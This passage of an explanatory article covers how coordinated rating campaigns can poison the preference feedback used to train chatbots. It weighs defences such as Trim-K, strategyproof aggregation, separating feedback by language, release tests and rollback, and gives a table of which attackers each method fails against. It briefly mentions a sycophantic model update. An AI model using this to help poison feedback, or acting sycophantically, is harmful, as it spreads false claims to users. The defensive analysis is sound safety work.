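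The correction makes learning less precise. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 when ε is 10% and 5 when it is 40%. Operators rarely know ε, so they usually have to tune it on held-out data.

A campaign breaks the assumption of random errors because its false votes all favor the same side of one subject. Suppose the operator again assumes 10% random errors, but 400 campaigners and 100 honest users vote on the border question. The false account gets 80% of the votes, and the corrected loss raises the model's preference for it to (0.8 − 0.1)/0.8, or 87.5%, because the correction treats some of the honest minority's votes as mistakes. Real models share weights between questions, so the exact figures would differ, but the formula still can't distinguish honest votes from false ones.

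Another approach is to reduce a label's influence as the model assigns a lower probability to the label being correct. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that Dr. DPO, an existing robust method, fails a test of this property, which requires a reversed label's influence to fall to zero.

Newer work deals with deliberate attacks. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) note in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that earlier robust methods mainly address random noise or changes in the data. Their method, Trim-K, calculates how far reversing each pair's label could push training, which depends on how differently the model represents the two answers. It then deletes the K pairs with the largest possible effect, without trying to identify the false labels. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

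Researchers have proved a limit on how far any set of up to K reversed labels can push training, but only for a simplified model, and they have run only preliminary tests on small neural networks. Trim-K helps most when the attacker has reversed the most influential pairs.

The operator has to choose K without knowing the size of the attack, and small languages lose a larger share of their votes for the same protection. Guarding against 200 false votes means deleting 10% of a stream of 2,000 votes but only 0.02% of a stream of a million. Trim-K may also miss the pairs that matter most to a national campaign. Two answers that differ only in which country owns an island may have similar representations, so the method could rank that pair low and keep it. The experiments did not test such pairs, so this is an inference.

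Models that learn continuously need a different defence, because the operator never has a finished dataset to trim. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, proposes raising the algorithm's reward estimates so that it keeps trying options that false feedback may have made look bad. The operator sets the increase according to how many comparisons it thinks an attacker can falsify. The method's guarantee holds only if the attacker falsifies no more than that number, and the researchers tested it in simulations rather than on a deployed chatbot.

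### Voting rules that remove the reason to lie

Raters who don't want to corrupt a model may still exaggerate their preferences to get their way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters have an incentive to exaggerate once they understand how the system combines their votes. A rule for combining votes is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by lying.

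Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how a rater can gain by lying. Suppose answer A is worth 0.5 to each of two raters, while B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. A method that maximises total value chooses A, which totals 1, over B, which totals 0.75. If the first rater pretends that A is worth nothing to them, A's total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses B, so that rater gains 0.25. They also prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make an existing method's results almost arbitrarily bad.

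With k raters, any method that removes this incentive completely (a "strategyproof" method) can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the best possible total value. The proof relies on a classic theorem about elections, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one voter or choose between two fixed options. One way to follow a single voter is random dictatorship, the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). The system follows a randomly chosen rater, so a group that makes up 20% of raters has a 20% chance of getting its way.

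Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a compromise that estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of an answer, then uses the median estimate for each feature. If 100 raters give a feature a weight of 1 and one more gives it −1,000, the average is about −8.9 but the median is still 1. A majority can still move the median. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so the method is poorly suited to users who have rated only a few answers. The guarantee also requires simplifying assumptions about how raters value answers.

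Strategyproof rules address dishonest reports of what people want. They don't help against campaigners who sincerely want the chatbot to repeat a false national story, because those people can spread it by voting honestly. Operators also can't rely on methods that adjust raters' weights over time, since *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) finds that these largely assume honest reporting.

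### Pooling languages or separating them

If an operator trains a separate adapter for each language, false votes in Danish can't change the weights that the model uses for Swedish or English. That would prevent attacks from spreading between languages, as some have in the laboratory. But Danish speakers would still be harmed, and their adapter learns from much less data, so a small group has more influence on it.

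A middle course is to borrow evidence from other languages when local evidence is thin:

estimated support = (n × local share + k × share elsewhere) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of local votes on a question, and k is the number of votes the outside evidence counts as. Suppose 80% of 50 local votes favour a false claim, compared with 20% elsewhere, and k is 100. The estimate is (40 + 20)/150, or 40%, so the false claim lacks a majority. With 5,000 local votes split the same way, the estimate rises to about 79% because the outside evidence has little weight.

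Borrowing would also override 50 Danish speakers who knew more about a Danish custom than everyone else. An operator could use a small k for local customs and a large one for questions of fact, but people on each side of a border dispute would disagree about whether it was a matter of local custom or of fact.

Valve, which runs the Steam game store, made a similar choice for its review scores. In August 2025 it began calculating a separate score for each language with at least 200 reviews, if the game had more than 2,000 reviews overall. Users see the score for their own language by default. Valve said that players' experiences could differ between regions because of translations, cultural references or network connections.

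Suppose a game has 10,000 reviews in other languages, 90% of them positive, and 5,000 in Chinese, 20% of them positive. A combined score would be 67%. With separate scores, an angry campaign in Chinese would no longer affect the 90% that other players see, but Chinese players would see 20%. A language needs at least 200 reviews to get its own score, but a small campaign can still move the score of a language just above that minimum. Fifty new negative reviews would lower a score based on 200 reviews from 90% to 72%.

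Separating feedback by language or region also makes legitimate local complaints easier to see. When *Hollow Knight: Silksong* came out in September 2025, many Chinese players gave it negative reviews because of its poor translation, while players elsewhere generally liked the game. Steam only displays review scores, so Valve can change how it combines them without retraining anything, whereas a chatbot operator that wanted to combine feedback differently would have to train its model again.

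### Tests, staged release and rollback

However the operator combines the votes, it can compare each new model with the previous one before release. It needs a fixed set of questions in every language, including questions about local disputes, and should keep some of them secret so that campaigners can't avoid them. It should also ask each question many times. If the old model gives a false account in 10% of 50 attempts and the new one does so in 40%, the difference is about 3.7 times its standard error and is very unlikely to be chance. With only ten attempts each, the same difference would be about 1.65 times its standard error, which is weak evidence.

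Native speakers have to help choose the questions, because an outsider may not know which local official or massacre a campaign might focus on. They should also read a sample of ordinary answers to look for problems nobody thought to test. The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia is a reason to use reviewers with differing politics, including some from the minorities a campaign might target.

In a staged release, the operator gives the new model to a small share of users first. If that share is 1% worldwide, the operator learns little about how the model behaves in a small language. If the language's speakers have 10,000 conversations a day, about 100 would use the new model. If one in 500 conversations concerned the border dispute, the operator would wait about five days to see one. The operator could instead give the new model to a larger share of that language's users and have reviewers read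 the relevant conversations. It should not rely on those users' ratings alone, since campaigners may be rating the new model too.

If a false claim gets through, the operator needs a stored copy, or checkpoint, of the model from before the attack. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update in 2025 because it still had the previous version. An operator that updated its model every five hours, as Cursor has done, would produce 144 versions in 30 days. If the false answer persisted once it had appeared, the operator could find the first affected version in about eight tests by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. It would then have to retrain from the last unaffected version without the suspicious votes to avoid losing a month of honest feedback.

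### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires some of these precautions, but only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These include many systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it learns from users' ratings.

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, if a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, its developer must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. OpenAI created a similar feedback loop when it trained newer models on answers full of goblin metaphors, although that was not a high-risk use. Article 15 also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It does not prescribe caps, bridging or tests in each language.

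The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system. It is debatable whether this covers ordinary users who coordinate their ratings, since they have permission to rate answers. People who run fake accounts in breach of the operator's rules fit the description better.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

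### Which attackers each method stops

The table matches each method with the attackers it handles best. Most entries are inferences from the arithmetic, proofs and simulations above.

| Method | Works best against | Fails against |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each account | A few accounts that vote heavily | Many accounts, whether real or fake |
| Influence limiter | A limited number of new fake accounts | Accounts that first earn credit on other subjects |
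| Bridging-based ranking | One political camp voting together | Claims that both camps support, or accounts posing as both camps |
| Ratings from a random sample of users | A crowd that answers a call to vote | A belief that most users share |
| Corrected DPO loss | Random mistakes | A campaign that dominates one subject |
| Trim-K | A limited number of false labels on influential pairs | More false labels than the operator planned for |
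| Median of raters' preferences | A minority with extreme votes | A majority |
| Separate training for each language | Harm spreading to other languages | Harm within the targeted language |
| Release tests and rollback | Any attacker whose claim is on the test | Claims that neither testers nor reviewers look for |

An operator could start with the cheapest protections, capping votes on each question and storing regular checkpoints. Neither requires knowing who the attackers are. The cap does nothing against real people who vote once each, so random sampling would be a sensible next step for languages with enough users.

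The hardest case is a national claim that most speakers believe, including people who otherwise disagree. The cap, the bridging test and the random sample would all let it through. A release test could still catch it if someone outside that consensus had written the question, but the operator would then have to decide what the model should say without relying on its users' votes.
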